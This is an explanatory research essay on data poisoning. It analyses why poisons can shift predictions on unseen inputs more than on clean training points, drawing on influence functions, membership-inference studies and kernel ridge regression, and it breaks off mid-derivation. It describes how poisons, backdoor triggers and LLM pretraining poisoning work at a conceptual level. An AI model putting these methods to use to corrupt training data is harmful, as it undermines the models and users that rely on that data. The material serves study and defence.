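# Why data poisoning can change predictions on unseen inputs more than on training points

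## Data poisoning and the two comparisons behind the gap

Data poisoning means altering part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves differently. The attacker does not need access to the model. They can post pages where a web scraper will find them, or send files to a service that retrains on whatever its users submit. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST's examples from outside the laboratory include Twitter users corrupting Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, and attackers sending millions of emails at about the same time to try to poison Gmail's spam filter.

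Data poisoning may change a model's predictions on unseen inputs more than on the examples the attacker used to test the poison, if those examples also appear, unaltered, in the victim's training set. The attacker adjusts the poison until it changes the predictions on these examples, so we might expect it to affect them most. But training also pulls the model towards the correct answers on them, and it exerts no such direct pull on inputs outside the set. Discussing whether and why unseen inputs change more requires some definitions, and in particular a distinction between two properties that these examples share, which are that the attacker tested the poison on them and that the victim trains on them.

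### Training and the ordinary generalisation gap

In supervised training each example $z$ is a pair: an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, such as "ship". The model is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A loss function $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

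$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

In practice, training uses gradient descent, which computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times.

An input is a member if it is in a model's training set and a non-member, or unseen, if it is not. Membership depends on the model, so the same photograph can be a member for one network and a non-member for another that was not trained on it. A clean training point is a member that the attacker has not altered and that still has its correct label.

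Models usually do better on their training points than on unseen inputs. The standard measure of this difference is the generalisation gap. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) defines it as the population risk minus the empirical risk. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the training set. A network with a loss of 0.05 on its training images and 0.30 on new ones has a generalisation gap of 0.25. This ordinary gap describes a single model and can arise without an attacker.

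### Poisoning as a problem on two levels

With an attacker there are two decisions to make, one after the other. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write them as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing a set of poisoned examples $\mathcal{D}_p$. The victim follows by training on the clean data $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ and the poison together. The attacker's score is the loss of the resulting model on a validation set $\mathcal{D}_v$:

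$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\; L(\mathcal{D}_v,\theta_*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_*\in\arg\min_\theta\; L(\mathcal{D}_{tr}\cup\mathcal{D}_p,\theta)$$

A budget caps the size of $\mathcal{D}_p$ at some fraction of the training set.

The problem is hard because the poison affects the score only through the trained parameters $\theta_*$. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is the product of the derivative of the score with respect to the parameters and the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the poison. Any deep-learning library can compute the first derivative. The second requires, in principle, differentiating through the victim's entire training run, which yields a metagradient. Most attacks use an approximation.

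Lu and colleagues compute the attacker's score on a held-out validation set. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey of attacks on machine learning, gives much the same formulation, with the attacker's loss computed on untainted data separate from the training set. Points in such a held-out set are tuned points, meaning that the attacker used their predictions as the objective, but they are not members of the training set.

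Other attacks define their objective on the training data. Lu and colleagues describe a simplification in which attacker and victim share a single loss on the training set plus the poison, but they warn that this objective does not necessarily reflect the poison's influence on test data. Gradient matching starts from a model trained on clean data. In the version meant to damage overall accuracy, the attacker computes the gradient that would make this model worse on its own training examples, then shapes the poison so that ordinary training on the mixture produces a similar gradient. This attack is tuned on clean training points, so the gap could reverse, with predictions changing more on those points than on unseen inputs. In some work on "unlearnable" data, which owners perturb to stop others from training on it, every training example is altered, so no clean training points remain to compare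 with unseen inputs.

### Targeted, availability and backdoor attacks

Attackers differ in which predictions they want to change, and NIST sorts poisoning attacks on that basis.

A targeted attack tries to change the predictions on a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting a few copies of the target with the wrong label. Most research therefore studies the clean-label setting, where the attacker can alter training inputs but somebody else assigns the labels. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of 200 test images and each of the ten classes, they made subtle changes to 100 of the 45,000 training images, then retrained a small network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from a late checkpoint. The probability of the chosen class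 rose in all 2,000 runs, but that class became the network's top prediction in only 37% of them, up from 10% before the attack.

Some targets are also much easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports the success rate of gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, and the rates vary substantially even within this one class. A comparison between two kinds of input therefore needs many inputs of each kind. With only a few, chance could produce a gap in either direction.

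An availability attack, which Lu and colleagues call indiscriminate, aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A crude version flips labels at random, which may require changing a large share of the training set. In an early example cited by NIST, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" emails full of words common in legitimate mail, which made it block legitimate mail more often.

A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a trigger. In the original 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoors dominate the work on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the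 number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as the dataset grows. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate on triggered inputs and what Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call clean performance, which the attacker wants to preserve to avoid detection. A successful backdoor should barely change predictions on either clean training points or clean unseen inputs, so comparing the two is most informative for availability attacks and for targeted attacks where the experimenter picks some targets from the training set.

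### The attack generalisation gap

Take some measure $m$ of the model's prediction at a point $z$, oriented so that a larger value is better for the attacker. It might be the loss on the correct label, or the probability of the class that the attacker wants. The poison effect at $z$ is the difference between a model trained with the poison and one trained without it:

$$E(z)=m(z;\theta_{\text{poisoned}})-m(z;\theta_{\text{clean}})$$

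Two runs on identical data also differ a little, because of random initial parameters and the random order of examples, so in practice $E$ should be an average over several runs. The attack generalisation gap is then the average effect on tuned points minus the average effect on unseen points that the attacker did not tune on:

$$G=\overline{E}_{\text{tuned}}-\overline{E}_{\text{unseen, untuned}}$$

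This is a working label, not an established term. A positive $G$ is the familiar outcome, in which the attack has overfitted to the predictions used to design it. When $G$ is zero, the attack changes predictions just as much on inputs that played no part in its design. When $G$ is negative, it changes predictions on those inputs more. The choice of $m$ can affect the result. Loss, probability and logits are on different scales and may rank the same two points differently, so a reported gap should include its units.

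When $m$ is the loss and the tuned points are the clean training points, the attack gap $G$ equals the ordinary generalisation gap of the clean model minus that of the poisoned model, with both gaps computed on clean data. This follows from rearranging the four loss terms in $G$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poisoning raises the average loss on clean training points from 0.05 to 0.15 and the loss on unseen inputs from 0.30 to 0.54. The effects are 0.10 and 0.24, so $G=-0.14$. The ordinary gap rises from 0.25 to 0.39, which is also a change of 0.14. In this setting, explaining why the attack gap is negative therefore means explaining why poisoning widens the ordinary gap by raising the loss more on unseen inputs than on clean training points.

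Wang and colleagues define a "poisoned generalization gap" that could be confused with $G$. It applies to adversarial training, a defence in which the model trains on the most damaging small perturbation of each input. Their gap is the difference between a single model's adversarial loss on fresh poisoned examples and its adversarial loss on the poisoned training set. Several attacks shrank this gap in their CIFAR-10 experiments. That result has no bearing on the sign of $G$, because $G$ compares two models and scores both on unaltered inputs.

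### Tuned on, or trained on?

The definition of $G$ does not specify whether the tuned points are members of the victim's training set. Inputs can differ both in whether the attacker used their predictions as an objective and in whether the victim trained on them. If an attacker tunes on clean training points and then checks the result on fresh data, both factors change at once, and the resulting number combines their effects.

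The grid below shows each possibility separately. The effects are invented for illustration and represent the average rise in loss that a poison causes in each group.

| Invented poison effects | Tuned on by the attacker | Not tuned on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member (unseen by the model) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Member (clean training point) | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Reading across a row gives the benefit of tuning with membership held fixed. In both rows it is positive, as one would expect of a competent attack. Reading down a column gives the consequence of membership with tuning held fixed, and in both columns members move much less. The gap runs along the diagonal, from the tuned members (0.10) to the untuned non-members (0.24). Going by way of the tuned non-members splits it into two steps:

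$$0.10-0.24=\underbrace{(0.10-0.30)}_{\text{membership}}+\underbrace{(0.30-0.24)}_{\text{tuning}}=-0.20+0.06=-0.14$$

So in this made-up case, the tuning worked on both members and non-members. The gap is negative only because membership reduced the attack's effect more than tuning increased it.

The split depends somewhat on which intermediate cell is used. Using the untuned members instead gives $-0.16$ for membership and $+0.02$ for tuning. The total is the same, but the shares differ because the effect of tuning is 0.06 on non-members and only 0.02 on members. An experimenter who reports a split should name the intermediate cell or report all four cells.

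The grid also shows that a poor search for a poison can shrink the gap, by shrinking the tuning term towards zero, but can't push it clearly below zero. A clearly negative gap requires either an effect tied to membership or a difference between the two samples of points, for instance if the tuned ones happened to be easier images. Drawing both samples at random from the same source removes such differences on average.

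Published attacks tend to cover only part of the grid. Rosser and colleagues tuned on test images, so their 2,000 runs belong in the top left cell. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024) compares cells within the top row by testing whether a poison optimised on specific samples of a target also works on variations of that target which the attacker did not have. Neither kind of sample is in the training set, so any shortfall on the variations reflects tuning, not training-set membership. The same attack could show a sizeable positive gap along the top row and a negative gap along the diagonal without contradiction.

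### How one training example changes another prediction

For a more mechanical picture of the poison effect there is a formula from classical statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning. Suppose the victim gives a training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss and trains to the new minimum. The rate at which the loss on some target example $t$ changes is the influence of $z$ on $t$:

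$$\mathcal{I}(z,t)=-\,\nabla_\theta L(t,\hat\theta)^{\top}\;H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\;\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the training example's gradient, which measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter. It determines how strongly, and in what direction, $z$ affects the model. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it barely affects the model.

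The middle factor in the formula is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $H$ describes how steeply that loss climbs as the parameters move away from their trained values. Because the formula uses the inverse of $H$, a pull in a steep direction shifts the parameters only slightly, while an equal pull in a flat direction shifts them a long way. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points, which is stronger where the loss climbs steeply.

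The first factor is the target's gradient, which converts the shift in parameters into a change in loss at $t$. If the parameters move in a direction that the loss at $t$ does not depend on, that loss stays the same however large the shift. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the training loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training examples. The gradient is 0.5 for the target $t$ and $-0.4$ for the training example $z$, and the curvature is 2. Adding another copy of $z$ gives it an extra weight of 1/1,000, so the target's loss changes by $-(0.5\times-0.4)/2\div1{,}000$, a rise of 0.0001. The gradients have opposite signs, so fitting $z$ better makes the model worse at $t$. If the curvature were 0.02 instead, the same example would raise the loss by 0.01, a hundred times as much. This is why a good poison changes the model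 along directions that the clean data barely constrain.

A clean-label attacker edits existing inputs, and a variant of the formula covers that case. If the input part of $z$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the target's loss changes by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(t,\hat\theta)^{\top}H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

where the bracket describes how the example's pull changes as its pixels change. The attacker picks the $\delta$ that makes this as large as possible within the permitted size. Rosser and colleagues replace the target's loss with any measurable behaviour of the model, such as the probability of a chosen class, and the rest of the expression keeps its shape.

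The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks do not meet that condition, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), reviewing recent studies, notes that in large language models the estimates can match the real effects of changing the data only weakly. The formula is still useful for seeing how membership could matter. It has the same form whether or not $t$ is a member, but if $t$ is a member, its own curvature is one of the $n$ terms averaged into $H$, so it contributes to the curvature that limits how far the parameters move. Training has also reduced the loss at $t$ directly, which often leaves a smaller gradient there. Either effect could make the same poison affect a member less than a comparable unseen input.

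Koh and Liang used the formula to attack a network that classified images as dogs or fish, retraining only its top layer on 1,800 images. For each of the 591 test images that the network classified correctly, they adjusted the pixels of a training image in the direction the formula gave, retrained, and repeated this up to 100 times, keeping the change too small to see. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the targets, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Because all the targets were test images, these results, like those from *Infusion*, belong in the top left cell of the grid and provide no data for the bottom row.

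## What has been measured on training points and on unseen inputs

No published study appears to directly compare a poison's effects on the clean training points it was tuned on with its effects on unseen inputs. Most poisoning papers report test accuracy or the success rate on chosen test images, and few report the effect on clean training points.

The closest evidence comes from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone who can query a trained model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training set. If the model was trained on psychiatric patients' records, a correct guess can reveal that someone was a psychiatric patient. The attack relies on the model behaving differently on training examples than on other inputs. In 2022, two research groups showed that poisoning can enlarge this difference, which required testing poisoned models on both kinds of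 input.

### The same image as a member and as a non-member

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) picked 250 random images from the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image they added between 1 and 16 copies, all with the same wrong label. For example, a picture of a ship might be added eight times with the label "frog". They trained 128 networks, each on all the mislabelled copies and a random half of the 50,000 original images. About half of the networks were therefore trained on a given image with its correct label as well as its mislabelled copies, and the others only on the copies.

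The membership test treats one network as the victim and the other 127 as references. It fits one bell curve to the confidence of the reference networks that trained on the correctly labelled target, and another to the confidence of those that did not. It then checks which curve better matches the victim's confidence. The researchers repeated this with each of the 128 networks as the victim.

At a threshold where the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, it detected 7% of members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies per target. Eight copies are about 0.03% of a network's training set. When the threshold was set to detect half of the members, the test wrongly flagged 24% of non-members without poisoning and 0.05% with it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, poisoning raised detection from 22% to 69% when 0.1% of non-members were wrongly flagged.

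A detection rate is related to the poison effect but doesn't measure it directly. The arithmetic that tied the attack gap to the ordinary generalisation gap also works for a single image, with the log-odds of the correct class in place of the loss. If poisoning widens the average distance in log-odds between networks that trained on the correctly labelled target and networks that did not, it has moved the log-odds further in the networks that did not. But detection depends on this distance relative to the spread of log-odds within each group, so a higher detection rate could come from a narrower spread instead.

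That alternative fits some of the images poorly. Tramèr and colleagues singled out the 5% of CIFAR-10 images whose membership was hardest to detect. Without poisoning, the test found 0.1% of these members, which is no better than chance because its false-positive rate was also 0.1%. With four mislabelled copies, it found 43%. Narrowing two curves that lie on top of each other doesn't separate them, so the poison almost certainly moved the non-members further than the members. If both curves were normal with equal spread, 43% would correspond to about 2.9 standard deviations between their means.

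The researchers also give confidence ranges for one image, a ship. Without poisoning, the networks' confidence in "ship" was 99.99% to 100% when the image was a member and 99.98% to 100% when it was not. With 16 mislabelled copies added, it was 0.4% to 28.5% for members and 0% to 2.4% for non-members. Confidence therefore fell by between about 71 and nearly 100 percentage points for members and by at least 97.5 points for non-members, while cross-entropy loss rose by 1.3 to 5.5 for members and by at least 3.7 for non-members. These ranges overlap and aren't averages, so they show the direction of the difference better than its size. Both groups started out almost certain, so starting confidence is unlikely to explain the difference, although Rosser and colleagues did find confident predictions harder to shift.

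These results fill both cells of the left-hand column in the previous section's grid. In every case the attacker aimed the poison at the target, though they designed it by hand, without optimisation. The same image serves as both a member and a non-member, so differences in difficulty between images can't explain the result. The membership term has the sign needed for a negative attack generalisation gap.

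That doesn't make the gap itself negative here. Even with up to 4,000 mislabelled images in the training set, the networks' test accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. A targeted member like the ship lost at least 71 points of confidence, while confidence on ordinary unseen images barely changed, so the gap along the diagonal is clearly positive. The gap would be negative only if members resisted the poison and the poison also affected unseen inputs it wasn't aimed at. A second limitation is that the experiment's "non-members" aren't truly unseen, because their pixels are in the training set under the wrong label and only the correctly labelled originals are missing.

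### Where the resistance comes from

Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme case as a warm-up, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. With $k=5$, the attacker adds four exact copies of the target, two with the correct label and two with a wrong one, plus a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. If the original is in the training set, the five closest examples are the original and its four exact copies, and the correct label wins by three votes to two. If the original is absent, the altered copy takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins three to two. Provided the clean classifier would have been right in both cases, the poison changes the prediction only when the target is not in the training set.

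The researchers give a similar explanation for neural networks, although these don't count votes. The original, labelled "ship", becomes an outlier among several copies labelled "frog". The network's loss on it is high, so training pushes the network strongly towards the correct answer. This happens only in networks trained on the original.

A defence based on this account capped each example's loss at 1 during training. The mislabelled copies still pushed confidence in the correct label very low, but the original no longer kept that confidence clearly higher for members than for non-members. Using more than one mislabelled copy now hurt detection at low false-positive rates. This is good evidence for the account, since the images and the poison stayed the same while the cap changed how strong the pull could be. The cap also applied to the mislabelled copies, however, so the evidence isn't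 perfectly clean.

The choice of poison also matters. When the four copies of a target each had a different wrong label, membership detection at low false-positive rates was worse than with no poisoning. The networks spread their predictions almost evenly over the classes, largely regardless of whether the original was in the training set. Poisoning made little difference to detection for images that were already outliers, such as a bird that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. For the 5% of images whose membership was easiest to detect, the test found 73% of members before any poisoning, which left less room for improvement.

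In a further experiment, the attacker had only a picture similar to the target, often of what looked like the same object from another angle. The attacker mislabelled copies of this picture and queried the networks on it. With four copies, the detection rate at the strict threshold was lower than with the exact target by a factor of less than 1.6. The correctly labelled target had therefore also protected predictions on the similar picture. If a test set contains many near-duplicates of training images, comparing training images with test images will understate the effect of being in the training set.

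### Adding poison until the prediction flips

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr and colleagues) used a fixed number of copies per target, while *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) tuned the number for each target. The attacker in *Chameleon* sees only the victim's predicted label, without a confidence score. When *Chameleon* combined the *Truth Serum* method with an existing label-only membership test, detection at a 1% false-positive rate dropped to zero, because the networks often misclassified the target whether or not they had trained on it.

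The choice of measure can change the result. The poison moves the log-odds of non-members further than those of members, but enough poison flips the predicted labels of both groups, so the difference disappears when only labels are compared.

The attack adds mislabelled copies of the target one at a time. After each addition, it trains eight networks without the correctly labelled original, and it stops once their average confidence in the correct label falls to 15%, or after six rounds. This took an average of 1.4 copies per target on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. The average on CIFAR-100 was 0.6, which means that for many images the networks had little confidence in the correct label before any poisoning. The attack then detected 22.8% of CIFAR-10 members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier label-only attack.

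The procedure never trains a network on the original. Chaudhari and colleagues considered this unnecessary because they had observed that, under poisoning, networks trained on the original tend to keep higher average confidence in its correct label than networks trained without it. In the CIFAR-10 example they plot, confidence falls faster in the networks trained without the original as copies are added. This is the most direct published observation of poisoning affecting non-members more than members. The plot covers only one image, but the attack's success on 500 targets and 64 victim networks suggests that the pattern is common.

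The attacker tunes the poison on non-members (the top left cell), and the same poison then acts on members (the bottom left). This is the reverse of the case at issue, but the observation also implies something about that case. If an attacker instead tuned on members, adding copies until the member networks got the target wrong, the networks trained without the original would usually have got it wrong already. Measured on the same image, the poison would have affected the untuned non-member at least as much as the tuned member.

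Two mislabelled copies shifted confidence on images close to the target about as much as on the target itself, but hardly changed it on a distant image, and overall test accuracy fell by less than two points. Comparing targeted members with unrelated test images would give a positive gap, as with *Truth Serum*.

Chaudhari and colleagues also trained victim models with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the model. At the strictest setting they highlighted, detection fell to zero. This fits the result with capped losses, but it is weaker evidence because the victim models' accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 49.4%.

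### Poison aimed at a class or at everyone

The right-hand column of the grid is for members and non-members that the attacker did not target individually. Tramèr and colleagues tested an untargeted attack in which a malicious party supplies half of a 25,000-image training set and gives all of its images the same label. They then tried to infer membership for 25,000 other images, half of which were in the honest party's share. Poisoning raised the share of members detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 9% to 16%. When the test was set to catch half of the members, the share of non-members it wrongly flagged fell from 24% to 3%. The separation between members and non-members therefore also grew for images that played no part in the design of the poison, though by less than for the 250 targets, even with half the training data corrupted.

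In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (NeurIPS 2022), Chen, Shen and colleagues attacked one class at a time with far less poison. Their attacker takes images of the chosen class from a separate pool and gives them random wrong labels. The victim trains on 10,000 clean images and 1,000 of these poisoned ones. Most of the victim's network is a fixed, pretrained feature extractor, and only two new layers on top are trained on the poisoned data.

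Membership scores are AUCs, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher on the membership test than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over attacks on each of the ten classes. The regularised networks were trained with a penalty on large weights.

| Feature extractor | AUC, no poison | AUC, poisoned | AUC, regularised, no poison | AUC, regularised, poisoned |
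|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.642 | 0.893 | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.733 | 0.935 | 0.524 | 0.522 |
| VGG16 | 0.619 | 0.899 | 0.524 | 0.525 |
| ResNet50 | 0.597 | 0.930 | 0.519 | 0.521 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.602 | 0.916 | 0.517 | 0.522 |

With the InceptionV3 extractor, the AUC for the airplane class rose from 0.69 to 0.93. A tenth as much poison still raised the ResNet50 average from 0.60 to 0.71.

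Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Mislabelled airplanes look much like clean ones, so the network can no longer fit the training set using general features of airplanes and has to learn details of individual images. Those details help it classify those images but not new airplanes. In the regularised networks, the membership test was close to guesswork both before and after poisoning, which is consistent with this explanation. Being in the training set may protect a point only when the network can fit that point closely.

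These results belong in the right-hand column because the attacker used neither the members nor the test images to make the poison. They also come close to the situation in which a negative gap could arise, since this poison affects a whole class of unseen inputs rather than one image. However, they don't include the size of the effect on each group, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Test accuracy across all classes fell by 1.6 to 3.6 points on the unregularised CIFAR-10 networks, but the main results contain no matching figure for accuracy on clean members. With that figure, the membership term in the right-hand column could be calculated directly.

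The study also tests a clean-label version, in which the attacker subtly alters correctly labelled images of other classes until the feature extractor represents them much like images of the chosen class. With the ResNet50 extractor fixed, this raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.86. When the victim also adjusted the extractor, the AUC rose only from 0.584 to 0.592. After this adjustment, the poisoned images were no longer close to the clean airplanes in the network's internal representation, so the network could tell them apart without memorising.

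Other poisons could reduce the difference between members and non-members. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to discredit membership tests, and proves that there is a trade-off between a test's advantage on models trained without poison and its advantage on models trained with it. Like the targets with four different wrong labels, this suggests that the sign of the membership term depends on the poison as well as on membership. An attacker who wants to expose members picks poisons that widen the difference, so results from privacy attacks probably overstate how much members would resist a poison made for another purpose.

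### Attacks that alter every training example

Attacks that perturb the whole training set, including the unlearnable data described earlier, produce a much larger difference between training and test performance. Networks typically fit the perturbed images almost perfectly but fail on clean test images. This large negative gap can't be attributed to training membership alone, because the training images carry the perturbation and the test images don't.

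Wang and colleagues describe poisoning of this kind as a map that moves every example by at most a fixed distance and so turns the clean distribution into a poisoned one. With that description, the observed difference in loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{clean}}^{\text{fresh}}-L_{\text{perturbed}}^{\text{train}}=\underbrace{\left(L_{\text{clean}}^{\text{fresh}}-L_{\text{perturbed}}^{\text{fresh}}\right)}_{\text{missing perturbation}}+\underbrace{\left(L_{\text{perturbed}}^{\text{fresh}}-L_{\text{perturbed}}^{\text{train}}\right)}_{\text{membership}}$$

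Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's loss is 0.02 on the perturbed training images, 0.10 on fresh images with the same kind of perturbation, and 2.50 on fresh clean images. The loss is 2.48 higher on the fresh clean images than on the training images. Of that difference, 2.40 arises because the clean images lack the perturbation, and the other 0.08 because they were not in the training set. A network that has learned to recognise the perturbation instead of the object would produce losses like these.

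One possible check is to test the network on the unperturbed versions of its training images. If it fails on those about as badly as on clean test images, the missing perturbation is causing the failure. The unperturbed versions still would not count as clean training points, so these attacks leave the bottom row of the grid empty. An attack that perturbs only part of the training set can fill that row, because the untouched examples can serve as clean training points.

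### Attacks tuned on unseen inputs

The remaining evidence comes from attacks tuned on inputs outside the training set. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) perturbed photographs of dogs so that a network trained on them would label a particular bird from the CIFAR-10 test set as a dog. To find the perturbation, they simulated two steps of training on the poisoned data, measured the loss for labelling the bird as a dog, and used its gradient to adjust the pixels. They then trained new networks from scratch for 200 epochs, six for each of ten birds. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs on ResNet20, and in 40% to 90% across the other networks and class pairs tested. Validation accuracy hardly changed unless the poison reached 10% of the data.

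Both of those measurements are in the top row of the grid. The tuned non-members moved a long way and the untuned non-members hardly moved, so tuning had a large benefit. The method searches for parameters that fit the training set and also mislabel the bird, so success leaves the clean training points mostly undisturbed. But comparing those points with the bird means comparing untuned members with tuned non-members, which is the grid's other diagonal.

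Huang and colleagues also found a different kind of overfitting. Poisons designed against a single network became specialised to that network's parameters and failed on networks with a new random start. The researchers dealt with this by averaging over 24 networks at different stages of training. To measure the gap, the effect on tuned points must therefore come from newly trained victims, because the networks used to design the poison would exaggerate it.

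Availability attacks cause larger changes on ordinary unseen inputs. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), for example, reports that corrupting 2.5% of the training data lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The clearest link to training points comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), who developed three attacks on linear classifiers that get past filters for anomalous training data. With 3% poison, their attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% for a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron, and from 12% to 29% for a classifier that tells positive from negative IMDB film reviews.

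Part of their method uses what they call decoy parameters, a setting of the model with low training error and high test error. The attacker chooses the decoy first and then looks for poison that makes training end there. This is easier than searching over poisons directly, because the destination is fixed. For a smooth convex loss, and leaving aside any penalty on large weights, training stops at the decoy $\theta_d$ if the gradients of the clean data and the poison cancel:

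$$\sum_{z\in\mathcal D_{tr}}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_d)+\sum_{z\in\mathcal D_p}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_d)=0$$

If the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data, the average poison gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the average clean gradient, and point the opposite way, to cancel it. The average clean gradient is small for a decoy that fits the clean training points well, but usually large for one that fits them badly, and so little poison might not be able to cancel a large one. An attacker who can add only a little poison therefore has a reason to prefer models that are right on the training points and wrong elsewhere, even if the attacker doesn't care about the training points themselves.

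Decoy parameters make it plausible that an attack could seriously damage predictions on unseen inputs while leaving clean training points almost untouched, but they don't show that this would happen if the attacker tuned on the training points. Koh and colleagues tuned their poison on the test set, so their errors of 24% and 29% belong in the top left cell of the previous section's invented grid (0.30), and the clean training points belong in the bottom right (0.08). In that comparison, tuning and membership both make the unseen inputs move more. If the attacker tuned on the training points instead, the two effects would work in opposite directions.

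## Explanation one: a training point's own label holds its prediction in place

A clean training point's correct label counteracts the poison's effect on the model's prediction for that point, while an unseen input has no such label. A short calculation gives the size of this difference for kernel ridge regression, a simple method that also approximates some very wide neural networks.

### Kernel ridge regression

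Kernel ridge regression predicts a number. To use it as a classifier, one can train it to output 1 for ships and 0 for everything else, then treat the output as a score for "ship". The method needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, and training looks for the function $f$ of this form that minimises

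$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

The sum measures how badly $f$ fits the labels. The norm $\lVert f\rVert$ is larger for functions that vary more sharply, so the other term favours smooth ones. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) derives the exact solution:

$$f(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

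Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the training labels, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each training input, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between every pair of training inputs.

The same predictions come from a statistical model in which the true function is random, with covariance $k$, and the labels are noisy, with variance $\lambda$. In that model some uncertainty about $f(x)$ remains after training:

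$$s(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

This remaining variance shrinks as more training inputs lie near $x$. It doesn't depend on the labels, so attacks that change only labels can't change it. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ also have a remaining covariance $c(x,x')$, given by the same formula with $x'$ in place of the second $x$ in each term.

### Adding one clean point

Start with a model trained on everything except the clean point $t$, and let $f_{-t}(t)$ be its prediction there. Let $s$ be the variance left at $t$ given the other data. Adding $t$ to the training set with its label $y$ changes the prediction to

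$$f(t)=h\,y+(1-h)\,f_{-t}(t),\qquad h=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

The new prediction is a weighted average of the point's own label and what the model would have predicted without it. The label's weight, $h$, is the point's leverage. In ordinary linear regression, leverage indicates whether an input is an outlier among the others, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. If $t$ has many close neighbours, they already determine its prediction, so $s$ is small and the label adds little. If $t$ resembles nothing else in the training set, its own label largely determines the prediction.

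Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, prove an equivalent result, that the error at $t$ when the model is trained without it equals the error when it is included, divided by $1-h$. They use this to estimate test error from a single trained model, without retraining for each left-out example.

Now suppose that an attacker changes only labels, and leaves $t$ alone. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies attackers of this kind, such as a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's records to get a loan approved. In one of its examples, changing two labels among thousands is enough to make a linear classifier read an unseen digit as a 4. Since the inputs stay the same, so do $s$ and $h$. Write $e(t)$ for the poison effect at $t$ when neither the clean nor the poisoned model trains on it. Subtracting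 the clean prediction from the poisoned one removes the label $y$ and leaves

$$E(t)=(1-h)\,e(t)=\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\,e(t)$$

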